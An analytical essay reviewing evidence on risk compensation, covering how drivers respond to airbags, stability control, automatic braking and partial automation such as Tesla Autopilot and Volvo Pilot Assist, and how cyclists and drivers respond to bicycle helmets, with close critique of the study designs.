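The lack of a significant effect on serious injuries is only weak evidence that airbags had no effect, because such injuries are so rare that a study of individual drivers would need to be very large to detect a modest benefit. If drivers with airbags had offset all the added protection by driving faster, they should also have had more collisions, as NASCAR drivers did with head and neck restraints. The lack of change in collisions suggests that they drove much as they had before.

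Other studies of airbags also disagree. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, cite a 1995 study which found that drivers with airbags drove more aggressively and put other people at greater risk, and a 2003 study which attributed the apparent harm to the kind of people who bought the first cars with airbags. The 2003 explanation seems more likely to me than drivers responding strongly to a device they never see working.

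### Stability control

Stability control uses much of the same hardware as anti-lock brakes but has the opposite record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared cars that had it as standard with earlier versions of the same models that did not, and estimated in 2010 that it lowered the risk of a fatal crash by 33%. The reduction was 49% for fatal single-vehicle crashes, the kind that anti-lock brakes seemed to make more common.

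In 2006 the institute had estimated a larger reduction in all fatal crashes, 43%. As with side airbags, either self-selection or growing reliance on the system could explain the decline. Even if drivers' behaviour caused all of it, they would have lost less than a quarter of the original benefit.

Drivers have little opportunity to respond to stability control by driving faster. It activates when the car is already starting to slide, which rarely happens to most people. Someone who drives on snow every winter might learn to depend on it, but someone who has never skidded hasn't experienced how much it helps. Stability control also requires no skill because it brakes the right wheel automatically, whereas anti-lock brakes help only if the driver presses hard, keeps pressing and steers sensibly.

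### Automatic emergency braking in Texas

Automatic emergency braking can make up for a driver who is not looking at the road, so it gives drivers an obvious reason to pay less attention. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024), two of whom had earlier found a complete offset for airbags, studied it in *AI at the Wheel* together with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and warnings about leaving the lane or about vehicles in the blind spot. They examined all accidents reported to the police in Texas from 2010 to 2018.

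To limit self-selection, the study compared different versions, or trim levels, of the same model. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX offered the systems from the 2015 model year, the middle version from 2018, and the basic version not at all during the study period. If buyers choose the most expensive version mostly for its leather seats or engine, buyers of the 2014 model should be much like buyers of the 2015 model. A change in accidents between the two model years would then reflect the systems and how people drove with them, rather than differences between the buyers.

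The systems were associated with 57% fewer accidents (margin of error about 46% to 66%) and 66% fewer fatal accidents (about 28% to 84%). These figures come from ordinary roads, so they already include the effect of any extra carelessness. They also count deaths outside the car, so drivers were not simply protecting themselves at the expense of pedestrians.

Self-selection could still explain part of the result. Drivers who never switched to a car with the systems generally crashed more than those who did, which suggests that the two groups differ. Maheshri and colleagues reply that drivers who never switched were a modest share of their sample, and that those who switched early had crash rates similar to those who switched late. They would also expect the benefit to be larger in heavier or more expensive cars if safer drivers had sought out safer vehicles. It was not systematically larger,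 except in the small group of cars costing more than $65,000.

Their equation also compares numbers of accidents without adjusting for how many cars of each version and model year were on the road. A new model year reaches customers gradually, so in its first calendar year it will have fewer accidents than an older one, whatever its equipment. Within each version, the cars with the systems were always the newer ones, so the systems could look better than they are, even if buyers never changed.

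The estimate also seems too large for what the systems can do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, calculated in 2018 that such systems could help prevent at most about 40% of crashes and 29% of deaths if every car had them. Yue and colleagues, whom Vertlib and colleagues cite, put the realistic figure at 13 to 30% of crashes, depending on the type of road. To get from 40% to 57%, f in Evans's formula would have to be about +0.4, which would mean that drivers had become much more careful. Some drivers may learn from the warnings to keep their distance, but an improvement this large is hard to believe. The true benefit is probably smaller, although the Texas estimate would have to be very far off for riskier driving to have cancelled the whole benefit.

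### Speeding tickets in Israel

The Israeli study by Vertlib and colleagues suggests that some drivers do take more risks when their cars have warning systems. It covered 2.6 million cars and the 132,901 speeding tickets police issued to them in 2018. The three systems studied warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian, but do not brake the car. Models with one of these systems had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without it.

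Vertlib and colleagues then used parking tickets as a sign of how willing drivers were to break the law. They found that the systems were linked to extra speeding only in car models with many parking tickets, and concluded that only people prone to violations compensate.

This conclusion is doubtful because the study compared 6,318 car models, not individual drivers. It used the total number of parking tickets for each model, and popular models collect more tickets of every kind. There were 31,080 cars of the most common model, a version of the Mazda 3, but only 20 of some others. These differences could produce much of the very close correlation between parking and speeding tickets. The analysis adjusted for the number of cars, but a simple adjustment may not remove the whole effect.

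The cars' age is another likely explanation. Warning systems are more common in newer cars, and in Ohio drivers of newer cars were faster whether or not they had anti-lock brakes. Vertlib and colleagues adjusted for distance travelled and for the type of car, such as family car or SUV, but not for its age. The kind of people who buy new cars could easily account for a difference of 11 to 14%.

Even if the systems did encourage speeding, the tickets do not show whether crashes increased. People may also respond by driving more, which speed cameras would not record. In one study that Vertlib and colleagues cite, older drivers drove many more hours and longer distances after they got a collision warning system. The extra driving exposes them to more danger, but it may also let them visit friends or do their own shopping again, a benefit that crash counts leave out.

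### Newer estimates for automatic braking

The most reliable figures for automatic braking are for rear-end crashes. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS estimated in 2017 that a warning alone reduced crashes from hitting the car in front by 27%, and a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. But cars with both were hit from behind 20% more often, a pattern similar to that for anti-lock brakes.

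In 2025 a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers estimated, from data on tens of millions of cars, that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from the 2015–17 model years and by 52% in those from 2021–23. The benefit might have shrunk if drivers were steadily learning to rely on the system, but better sensors in the newer cars could have hidden some growth in carelessness.

These figures are easier to believe than those from Texas, because they cover the crashes the system is designed to prevent. Rear-end crashes make up about 30% of police-reported crashes in the United States. Halving them would reduce the total by about 15%, so automatic braking could account for only part of a 57% fall.

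### Does it matter whether drivers notice the device?

Hedlund's first condition, that people must notice a safety measure, explains some of these results. Drivers hardly notice stability control, and it kept most of its benefit, while the taxi drivers who compensated for anti-lock brakes had probably felt them working. But automatic emergency braking is more noticeable than either, because it flashes, beeps and occasionally stops the car, and it still prevents about half of rear-end crashes.

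The benefit a driver can get from a device may matter more. Anti-lock brakes shorten the stopping distance on a wet road, so a cab driver in a hurry can follow the car ahead more closely. Automatic braking is much less useful for aggressive driving, because following too closely sets off the alarm and a sudden automatic stop is unpleasant. Drivers who have it are mainly tempted to look away from the road.

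The devices also differ in how much they depend on the driver. If a driver looks at a phone because the car has automatic braking, that system may still prevent a crash. Anti-lock brakes work only when the driver presses the pedal, so some of their disappointing results may have come from drivers using them badly rather than taking more risks.

Automatic braking protects pedestrians and cyclists less well than people in other cars, so a driver who relies on it is still a danger to them. In the 2025 estimates, versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by only 9%. If drivers look away more often because the system usually prevents collisions with other cars, pedestrians and cyclists would bear most of the added risk, which would not show up in rear-end crash figures.

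## Bicycle helmets

Cyclists have little protection from drivers who look away, and they usually add some by wearing a helmet. Critics claim that helmets also create new dangers, by leading cyclists to take more risks and drivers to pass them more closely. Two psychologists have also proposed that wearing a helmet makes people bolder at anything, even a computer game. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

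### Do cyclists ride faster with a helmet?

The Norwegian researchers Fyhri and Phillips tested whether cyclists take more risks when wearing a helmet, in a series of experiments described in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, a review by Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019). In the first, published in 2011, 35 people in Oslo rode 400 metres downhill with and without a helmet. Those who normally wore one rode more slowly without it and said they felt less secure, while the others showed no difference. In the second, from 2013, 27 people rode with one hand off the handlebars to make any effect of the helmet easier to detect. The results were similar, and heart measurements suggested that habitual wearers were under more strain without their helmets.

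Fyhri and Phillips saw these results as support for risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues count them as evidence against it. They argue that slowing down without a helmet does not prove that people speed up when they start wearing one. They are right, but habitual wearers took more care when less protected, which is also risk compensation. They may have been uneasy mainly because riding bareheaded was unfamiliar, in which case their caution would fade, as Swedish drivers' caution did after Sweden switched to driving on the right. A helmet law affects people who don't already wear helmets, and in these experiments such people did not speed up when they wore one.

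Cyclists who don't normally wear a helmet may need time to get used to one before it affects how they ride. Fyhri's group tested this in 2018 with 31 such people, who rode a 2.4 km downhill route with and without a helmet, then spent up to two hours getting used to the helmet and repeated the test. Even then, their speeds with and without it differed by only about 0.3 km/h, and a gain of more than about 1.5 km/h was outside the margin of error. However, habitual wearers might come to rely on a helmet over months or years, which is much longer than the study allowed.

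Men in Bordeaux rode faster with helmets, averaging 19.2 km/h against 16.8 km/h without. The difference appeared only in places where cyclists were generally slow, and women showed none. The data came from a trial in which researchers gave free helmets to some people who borrowed city bicycles and not to others, depending on the day they came. This could have been an excellent test of risk compensation, but hardly anyone wore the helmets. *Investigating Helmet Promotion for Cyclists* (Constant, Messiah and colleagues, 2012) reports that cameras later recorded 270 of the people who had received a helmet, and only 28 of them were ever wearing one. The speed comparison was therefore between people who chose to wear a helmet and people who did not.

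Helmets and speed may also go together because people put on a helmet when they are planning a long, fast ride. In a German study, researchers put sensors and cameras on the bicycles of 76 people and recorded 3,416 trips over four weeks. Trips with a helmet were faster, but they were also longer. After the researchers adjusted for trip length and other factors, helmets made no difference to speed.

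Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies and judged that 18 gave no support to risk compensation, three gave mixed results and two supported it. This count is less decisive than it sounds, since only the three Norwegian experiments measured how the same people rode with and without a helmet. Ten of the studies found that helmet wearers behaved more safely than non-wearers. A survey of more than 112,000 schoolchildren, for example, linked going without a helmet to smoking, drinking, truancy and bullying. In San Francisco, 37% of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, compared with 55% of those without helmets.

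These figures may only reflect self-selection, since a careful person could ride a little less carefully with a helmet and still be safer than most others. The same problem weakens a newer study with the opposite result. According to Vertlib and colleagues, cyclists in that study who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they did not wear one.

The two studies that Esmaeilikia and colleagues count as support for risk compensation both came from the laboratory of Ian Walker, a psychologist at the University of Bath. One was about drivers and the other used a computer game, so neither measured how cyclists ride.

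New South Wales, Australia, is a better test of what happens when many people start wearing helmets at once. After the state introduced a helmet law, use among cyclists aged 16 or over rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991, and observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before. Like the Newfoundland seat-belt study, this suggests that new wearers did not become noticeably reckless, although the law may have led some of the less obedient cyclists to give up riding.

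Studies of ski helmets disagree too, according to *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* (Ruedl, Posch and colleagues, 2019). In one group of 700 skiers, those who called themselves risk-takers were more likely to wear a helmet, but in another of about 1,800 skiers and snowboarders, helmet wearers said they went more slowly. Ruedl's group measured the speed of more than 500 people with a radar gun. Self-described risk-takers were 8 km/h faster on average, but no more likely to wear a helmet. In a later survey, however, a quarter of helmet wearers believed the helmet made them ski or snowboard faster or more riskily. For their 2019 study, the researchers reasoned that if helmets made skiers reckless, wearers should injure other parts of the body more often. They compared 82 skiers who had a torn knee ligament with 446 uninjured skiers and found similar helmet use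 in both groups. But only 24 of the 528 skiers had no helmet, so the study could hardly have detected a difference.

### How closely drivers pass

Critics of helmets most often cite *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007). Walker rode 320 km through the English cities of Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden distance sensor on his bicycle. Every few kilometres he changed how far he rode from the edge of the road and whether he wore a helmet. The sensor recorded 2,355 passing vehicles, which came 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore a helmet.

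Part of this difference arose because Walker rode 25 cm from the edge, where drivers left him the most room, less often with the helmet than without it. He was there for 35% of the passes without a helmet and 21% of those with one. In *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, Olivier and Walter (2013) adjusted for his position, vehicle size and the city, which reduced the difference to 5.8 cm.

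Olivier, who later worked on the review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, does not dispute that drivers came slightly closer on average. He and Walter argue that this matters only if it produces more dangerously close passes. They defined a close pass as one nearer than one metre, a common recommended minimum, and found no significant difference. They also tried other thresholds:

| Threshold for a close pass | Close passes with helmet | Close passes without helmet | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
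|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.01 (0.33 to 3.11) |
| 1 m | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.13 (0.76 to 1.68) |
| 1.5 m | 50.8% | 43.0% | 1.21 (1.02 to 1.44) |
| 2 m | 90.4% | 85.1% | 1.46 (1.13 to 1.89) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that close passes were more common with the helmet, after adjusting for the other factors. If the interval includes 1, the result could easily be chance. At every threshold, drivers made more close passes when the rider wore the helmet, but the difference is statistically significant only at 1.5 and 2 metres.

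This is largely because only 109 vehicles passed within one metre, while 1,102 passed within 1.5 metres. Olivier and Walter calculated that a reliable test for a small effect at one metre would need about 14,000 passes, six times as many as Walker recorded. Their result therefore does not rule out an effect of helmets on close passes.

The data also do not show that helmets make a difference to how often drivers pass within one metre. If every driver had moved 8.5 cm closer, we would expect roughly 6.5% of the passes with a helmet to be that close, assuming that the distances follow a bell curve. The actual figure was 5.2%, and chance could explain the gap between it and either the expected 6.5% or the 4.1% without a helmet.

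Olivier and Walter also objected that Walker's sample was so large that a trivial difference looked significant. A large sample makes small differences easier to detect, but it doesn't make finding a false one more likely. They also argued that when they sorted the passes into bands by distance, the average distance differed significantly only among passes wider than two metres. But a driver who passes at 1.47 metres instead of 1.55 falls into a lower band, so the average within each band can stay almost the same even if every driver passes closer.

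Walker and the statistician Dorothy Robinson replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019) that sorting passes into close and not close discards information, and that a slightly different threshold would reverse the result. In their new analysis, drivers passed an average of 0.23 standard deviations closer when the rider wore a helmet. They thought this difference could matter if near misses and collisions are part of one continuum.

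Walker and Robinson suggested that anyone who wanted a legal threshold should use the 1.5 metres required in Spain and Germany. Igor Radun of the University of Helsinki, another author of the 2019 review, pointed out in a blog post that Walker himself had used one metre to illustrate his results in 2007. Neither distance marks a sudden change in danger. The few most extreme events in Walker's data show no clear pattern. A bus and a lorry hit him during the study, both times while he was wearing a helmet, but the only two passes recorded at less than 50 cm happened when he was not wearing one.

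The way Walker collected the data is a bigger problem than the threshold. He was the only rider, and he knew what he was testing. Radun suggests that Walker could have affected drivers without meaning to, for instance by moving his head as if about to turn, which might make them leave more room. Walker also excluded some passes after watching the video, and Radun suspects that Walker made these decisions alone. Radun knew of no study elsewhere that had repeated the result.

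Even if drivers do pass helmeted cyclists more closely, risk compensation may not be the reason. Drivers might be compensating on the cyclist's behalf, because they think a helmeted cyclist would suffer less in a collision, but Walker thought it unlikely that most drivers would regard any collision as acceptable. His other explanation was that drivers see helmeted cyclists as more experienced and less likely to swerve. An earlier British study had found that drivers often thought of them as more serious and predictable. Drivers also left Walker 14 cm more room when he wore a long wig and looked like a woman from behind, perhaps because they expected a woman to ride less predictably.

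Walker, Garrard and Jowitt later tested the idea that drivers respond to signs of experience. In *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance on drivers’ overtaking proximities*, they compared outfits ranging from a sport cyclist's clothes to a vest with "novice cyclist" on the back. Drivers left about the same room for both. This counts against the explanation Walker had found more plausible, but it doesn't support the other one.

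### The balloon game

The claim that helmets make people bolder in general comes from Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They told 80 people they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, and attached the eye tracker to a bicycle helmet for 39 and to a baseball cap for the other 41. The eye tracker did not work, but the experimenter pretended to adjust it, and nobody mentioned safety.

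The participants then played a computer game in which they pumped up 30 balloons. Each pump earned imaginary money, but the balloon would burst at a random point between the first and the 128th pump, and the player would lose the money earned on it. Players could stop at any time and keep the money. On balloons that did not burst, people with the helmet pumped 40.4 times on average and people with the cap 31.1 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences, with 23.2 out of 40 against the cap group's 18.8. Their anxiety did not change significantly when they put on the helmet, so feeling calmer does not explain the difference.

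Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet worked by social priming, in which seeing or wearing a helmet activates the idea of protection and so makes risky actions come to mind more readily, even if the helmet cannot make those actions safer. If this is right, Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safety measure is wrong, or at least incomplete. The participants must have noticed the helmet, but they had no reason to think of it as protection in a balloon game.

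There are several reasons to doubt that the helmet made people bolder. The questionnaire is supposed to measure a lasting trait, which putting on a helmet should not change. Gamble and Walker did not measure sensation seeking or risk-taking beforehand, so they could not check whether the helmet group was already more adventurous. Random assignment makes such a large difference unlikely, but it can happen with 80 people. The experimenter also knew who was wearing a helmet and could have treated them differently. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many other well-known results about social priming, so a single small experiment needs more support than usual.

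Taking more risks in the balloon game was also sensible. A player who wanted to earn as much as possible would aim for about 64 pumps. After that, the chance of a burst outweighs the extra money from another pump. Both groups stopped far too early. At their average numbers of pumps, the people with helmets would earn roughly a sixth more per balloon than the people with caps. Being less cautious in a game played for imaginary money does not necessarily mean being reckless on a bicycle, where a mistake can cause injury.

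The Norwegians who did not normally wear a helmet did not ride faster with one on, although they should have if helmets made people bolder at everything. Gamble and Walker suggest that these riders may have responded differently because they knew they were riding both with and without a helmet. This is almost the opposite of Geller's argument about seat belts, that people compensate only when they notice a change. Both arguments are plausible, but if supporters of risk compensation can choose whichever fits the result, almost no experiment can count against the theory.

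### Injuries and helmet laws

Helmets protect cyclists' heads in a crash. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) compares the main statistical summaries of the evidence. The largest, which combined 55 studies, found that the odds of a serious head injury were 60% lower for cyclists with helmets, and the odds of a fatal one 71% lower. An early summary suggested that helmets might increase neck injuries, but two larger ones found no clear effect, so bicycle helmets do not seem to have brought the rise in neck injuries seen in football.

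Most of these studies compare people who have already crashed, so they come close to measuring the engineering effect but provide little evidence about risk compensation. If helmets made cyclists crash twice as often but protected their heads just as well in each crash, the results might be the same. Büth and colleagues report that adjusting one summary for possible risk compensation gave nearly identical results, but this cannot rule out an increase in crashes.

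Helmeted cyclists would have to crash about two and a half times as often to cancel a 60% reduction in serious head injuries. Even the men in Bordeaux were only 14% faster with helmets. Closer passing is also unlikely to cause that many extra crashes. In a British survey that Walker cites, collisions with overtaking vehicles made up less than 4% of the accidents that cyclists reported. If these collisions increased in line with passes closer than one metre, they would rise by a little over a quarter, adding only about 1% to all accidents. The added harm could be proportionally larger, because overtaking collisions are especially dangerous and were the leading cause of cyclists' deaths in a London survey. Helmets also don't protect arms and legs, so any extra crashes would mean more injuries there.

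In principle, studies of helmet laws can detect extra crashes, because they count everyone who gets hurt. A summary of 21 such studies found that the laws reduced head injuries, particularly serious ones, and an Australian study found a 46% fall in fatal crashes. But a law can discourage cycling, so injuries may fall simply because fewer people are riding.

Cycling UK (2024), which campaigns against helmet laws, cites figures for children in New South Wales. In the second year of the law, observers counted 44% fewer child cyclists, but serious and fatal injuries among them fell by only 32% and head injuries by 40%. Serious and fatal injuries per child counted therefore rose by about a fifth, and head injuries by about 7%. More reckless riding could explain this, but so could other changes. Children who rarely cycled may have been the first to give up, leaving those who rode farther and so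 had more chances to crash. Drivers may also have paid less attention to cyclists once there were fewer of them.

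## What drivers do when the car steers for them

Partial automation, unlike a bicycle helmet, takes over part of the user's task. The driver mostly has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong, and many drivers do not keep watching. They read messages, eat or take both hands off the wheel. This looks like risk compensation, but drivers may also stop paying attention for other reasons.

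### Four explanations

A driver who compensates for risk may judge, perhaps correctly, that looking at a phone is less dangerous while the car holds its lane, and so look more often. A driver who over-trusts the system believes it can do things it can't, such as stop for a lorry standing across the road. In vigilance decline, the driver knows what the system cannot do but pays less attention over time because almost nothing happens. Loss of practice takes the longest to develop. After months of letting the car do most of the steering and braking, the driver has become worse at both.

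| Explanation | When drivers should perform worst | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | On easy roads, when they have something better to do | Making inattention costly |
| Over-trust | Where the system is weak but has not failed them yet | Learning exactly where it fails |
| Vigilance decline | Late in a long, uneventful drive | Breaks, or more to do |
| Loss of practice | After months of use, even in a car without the system | Driving by hand |

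An experimenter could isolate vigilance decline by explaining the system's limits, taking away the phone and paying drivers well for every hazard they spot. Drivers who had been compensating or over-trusting should then do well. If they still miss more hazards in the second hour than in the first, they cannot keep watching even when they want to. The experimenter could separate over-trust from risk compensation by explaining the limits but leaving the phone. Over-trusting drivers should then look up more where the system is weak, while risk compensators, who had judged it correctly all along, have no reason to change. Loss of practice should show up when drivers go back to a car without the system.

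All four can affect the same driver. Over-trust also makes compensation more dangerous, because a driver who overestimates the system will overestimate how much extra risk it can offset.

### Adding trust to risk homeostasis

Liu and Hiraoka (2018), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, combined trust with Wilde's theory. In their account, ordinary drivers judge risk from the hazards they see and from how skilled they think they are, and then adjust to it as Wilde described. In a car with automation, their judgement also depends on how much they trust the system. Drivers learn what to expect from the system by using it, and the more they trust it, the less risk they perceive, so they relax as they would if the road had become safer.

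Under Liu and Hiraoka's definition, drivers over-trust a system only when they trust it in a situation it cannot handle. A driver could therefore read a book for an hour without over-trusting the car, then begin to over-trust it when the car approaches a stopped lorry that its sensors cannot detect. Some drivers misunderstand what a system is for and expect adaptive cruise control to make an emergency stop. Others misunderstand how it works and rely on lane keeping where the painted lines have worn away.

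The model explains how someone can respond sensibly to the risk they perceive and still crash because they misjudge that risk. But like risk homeostasis, it gives no independent way to measure the level of risk a driver accepts. Liu and Hiraoka also give no equation for how much a given amount of trust reduces attention. The model also does not cover a driver who perceives the risk correctly and dozes off anyway.

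Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka's *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) reports a driving simulator experiment that tested part of the idea. Thirteen people drove with adaptive cruise control at 100 km/h, and ten of them provided usable data. The system handled every situation in the first two drives, which lasted about 20 minutes each. At the end of a third drive, a lorry ahead swerved to avoid a stopped vehicle that the system could not handle, and five of the ten drivers crashed.

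The drivers reported their trust continuously by pressing paddles on the steering wheel. Those who reported more trust during the emergency braked later, with a correlation of 0.75. But leaving the paddles alone counted as complete trust. A driver who was slow to notice the danger would have pressed a paddle late and braked late, so the correlation could arise even if trust had no effect on braking. A better comparison uses trust over all three drives. Two cautious drivers reported complete trust less than 10% of the time, and neither crashed. The other eight reported it more than 84% of the time, and five of them crashed. This fits the model, but with only ten drivers it could easily be chance.

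People's stated trust in an automated car may also be a poor guide to how they use it. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 students watched videos of an automated car. In the first ten videos, the car either always succeeded or always failed. In the next twenty, it succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. The students' trust ratings soon matched the car's performance, whichever videos they had seen first. But when the researchers paused each video and asked whether they would take over, their answers still depended on those first ten. The students weren't really driving, so their choices had no real consequences. If real drivers respond the same way, someone whose first weeks with a system go smoothly may keep leaving it in control even after admitting that it makes mistakes.

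### Owners and borrowers in Virginia

Cameras in people's cars can record what drivers do when no experimenter is present. *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a Virginia Tech study by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), used two sets of these recordings from the Washington area. One set covered about a year of driving by each of 30 people who owned cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The other came from 120 people who each borrowed such a car for four weeks.

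When the owners used both systems together, their odds of doing something that took their eyes or hands off driving were 1.8 times as high as when they drove without them. For example, if they did such things 20% of the time when driving by hand, they would do them about 31% of the time with the systems on. They also looked away more often and for longer. The borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to do other things while driving by hand.

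Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers at first test the system without trusting it, and later rely on it too much. The borrowers would still have been in the early phase. But the owners had also chosen to buy these cars, while the borrowers had received detailed training in how the systems worked. Either difference could explain the results without any change over time, and only a study that follows the same people can show such a change.

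The owners drove at least 10 mph over the speed limit in 11% of the sampled periods with both systems on, compared with 17.5% in similar conditions with the systems off. If they were compensating for the added safety, they did so by doing other things while driving, as Mannering does when he plays with the music in his newer cars. Measuring only speed would have suggested that the systems made these drivers more careful.

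The borrowers were drowsy in 5.4% of the sampled periods with both systems on, compared with 3.4% with neither. Watching an automated car may be dull enough to make drivers drowsy, but people may also switch the systems on when they are already tired or have a long, monotonous drive ahead. The researchers reduced this problem for the owners by matching their periods by driver, day of the week, time of day and speed, but they did not do so for the borrowers. The owners were drowsy too rarely to show whether the systems made a difference.

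Crash and near-crash rates did not rise and fall with distraction. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study (2019), owners were more distracted with the systems on, but their rate of such events was not significantly different. Borrowers were less distracted with the systems on but had a higher rate, perhaps because they were trying out what the cars could do. Owners had only 147 events and borrowers 54, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of distraction.

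### A month with a Volvo

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars for four weeks and compared each driver's behaviour in the first two weeks with the last two. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) originally reported on 20 drivers, half in a Volvo S90 with the Pilot Assist system and half in a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. It said that Volvo drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

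The institute later found errors in its staff's coding of the Volvo videos and had the videos recoded. It left out the Range Rovers, because nobody had checked that data in the same way, and replaced the figure of 12 with 17. Its correction describes this as an increase since the start of the study. However, *Rinse and repeat*, a later analysis of the same ten drivers by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), reports that the odds in the second fortnight were 17 times those for driving by hand and 9.6 times those for Pilot Assist in the first fortnight.

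Both numbers make the behaviour sound more alarming than it was. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second. But the ten drivers together used the system for only about an hour of the driving analysed in the second fortnight, so the result is based on roughly four minutes of hands-off driving. The margin of error runs from 3 to 88 times the odds for manual driving. Hand position is also weak evidence of where drivers were looking, since someone can watch the road carefully without touching the wheel.

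Reagan and colleagues added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 139 hours of driving on motorways and similar roads. Volvo had updated the software between groups. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on activities such as using a phone, pressing console buttons, eating or grooming.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
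|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first. They did fewer other things while driving with Pilot Assist than without it in the first fortnight, but more than three times as many as before in the second. Dunn and colleagues could only infer this pattern by comparing different people. It fits both risk compensation and over-trust, because drivers need some experience before they can judge, or misjudge, what the system can do. Vigilance decline within a single drive does not explain why people became less attentive from one fortnight to the next.

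IIHS's summary of this research, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second fortnight. Over the whole month, weighted by hours driven, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time on other activities, compared with 14% of its time driving by hand. Group B's figures were about 11% and 12%. The rise during the month is more worrying than the monthly average because an owner will use the car for years, but a month is too short to show where the rise stops.

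Drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of the time that Pilot Assist was on, from the start of the study to the end. They had the newest software, which kept the steering assistance on in more places. They also drove more on motorways and used the system far more than the other groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later version of the paper, suggests that they adapted quickly because they spent so much time on the roads where the system works best.

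The training before the drive also differed. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while the researchers stressed its benefits to group C. If this difference mattered, it would support the over-trust explanation, because what drivers hear about a system should affect what they believe it can do. But the groups differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference was responsible, and with only nine people, one or two unusual drivers could change the average.

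### Learning to satisfy a Tesla

In another IIHS and MIT study, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), fourteen people with no experience of partial automation borrowed a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot monitored their attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and stayed off for the rest of the trip.

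Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half came while they had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning did not necessarily mean the driver was inattentive. The drivers also learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while those that escalated fell by 64%.

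They also spent more of the time around a warning looking away or doing other things, and after it stopped they took their hands off the wheel sooner than before. A driver who nudges the wheel on schedule to keep eating is choosing to do something else, not just failing to stay vigilant, and has learned exactly what the car allows. The recordings do not show whether these drivers also knew what Autopilot could safely handle, which would make their behavior risk compensation, or mistook the absence of an alarm for safety, which would make it over-trust in the car.

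The researchers examined behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds before and after them, so their results do not show how attentive the drivers were over the whole month. The most extreme behaviour also came from a few people. Four drivers were locked out of Autopilot, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. According to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users were willing to do things unrelated to driving while using it, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The systems differ in what they can do and what they demand of the driver, but they also attract different buyers, so the survey cannot show that one system makes people less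 careful than another.

Some studies found drivers more attentive than these results suggest. Dunn and colleagues cite early results from MIT in which Tesla owners using Autopilot either acted before a difficult situation developed or responded to it at once. In interviews, other Tesla drivers said that they did other things only where they had learned it was safe, and kept a margin in case they were wrong. Drivers who compensate for risk without over-trusting the system should behave this way, but people would also like to describe themselves this way. Reagan and colleagues describe a study in which, after six weeks of practice, drivers' measured mental workload was higher with partial automation than without it. Supervising a car evidently takes much more effort on some roads than on others.

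### Feeling alert and being alert

Drivers may react too late when automation fails, even if they never touch a phone. In simulator studies by Young and Stanton, cited by Dunn and colleagues, drivers with more automation had less mental work and took 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to respond when it failed unexpectedly. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 to 42 metres in that time. In another study, Schwarz and colleagues told drivers to stay alert for a failure, but the drivers still did other things and failed to recover when it came. These drivers knew the system could fail, so ignorance of its limits does not fully explain their behaviour.

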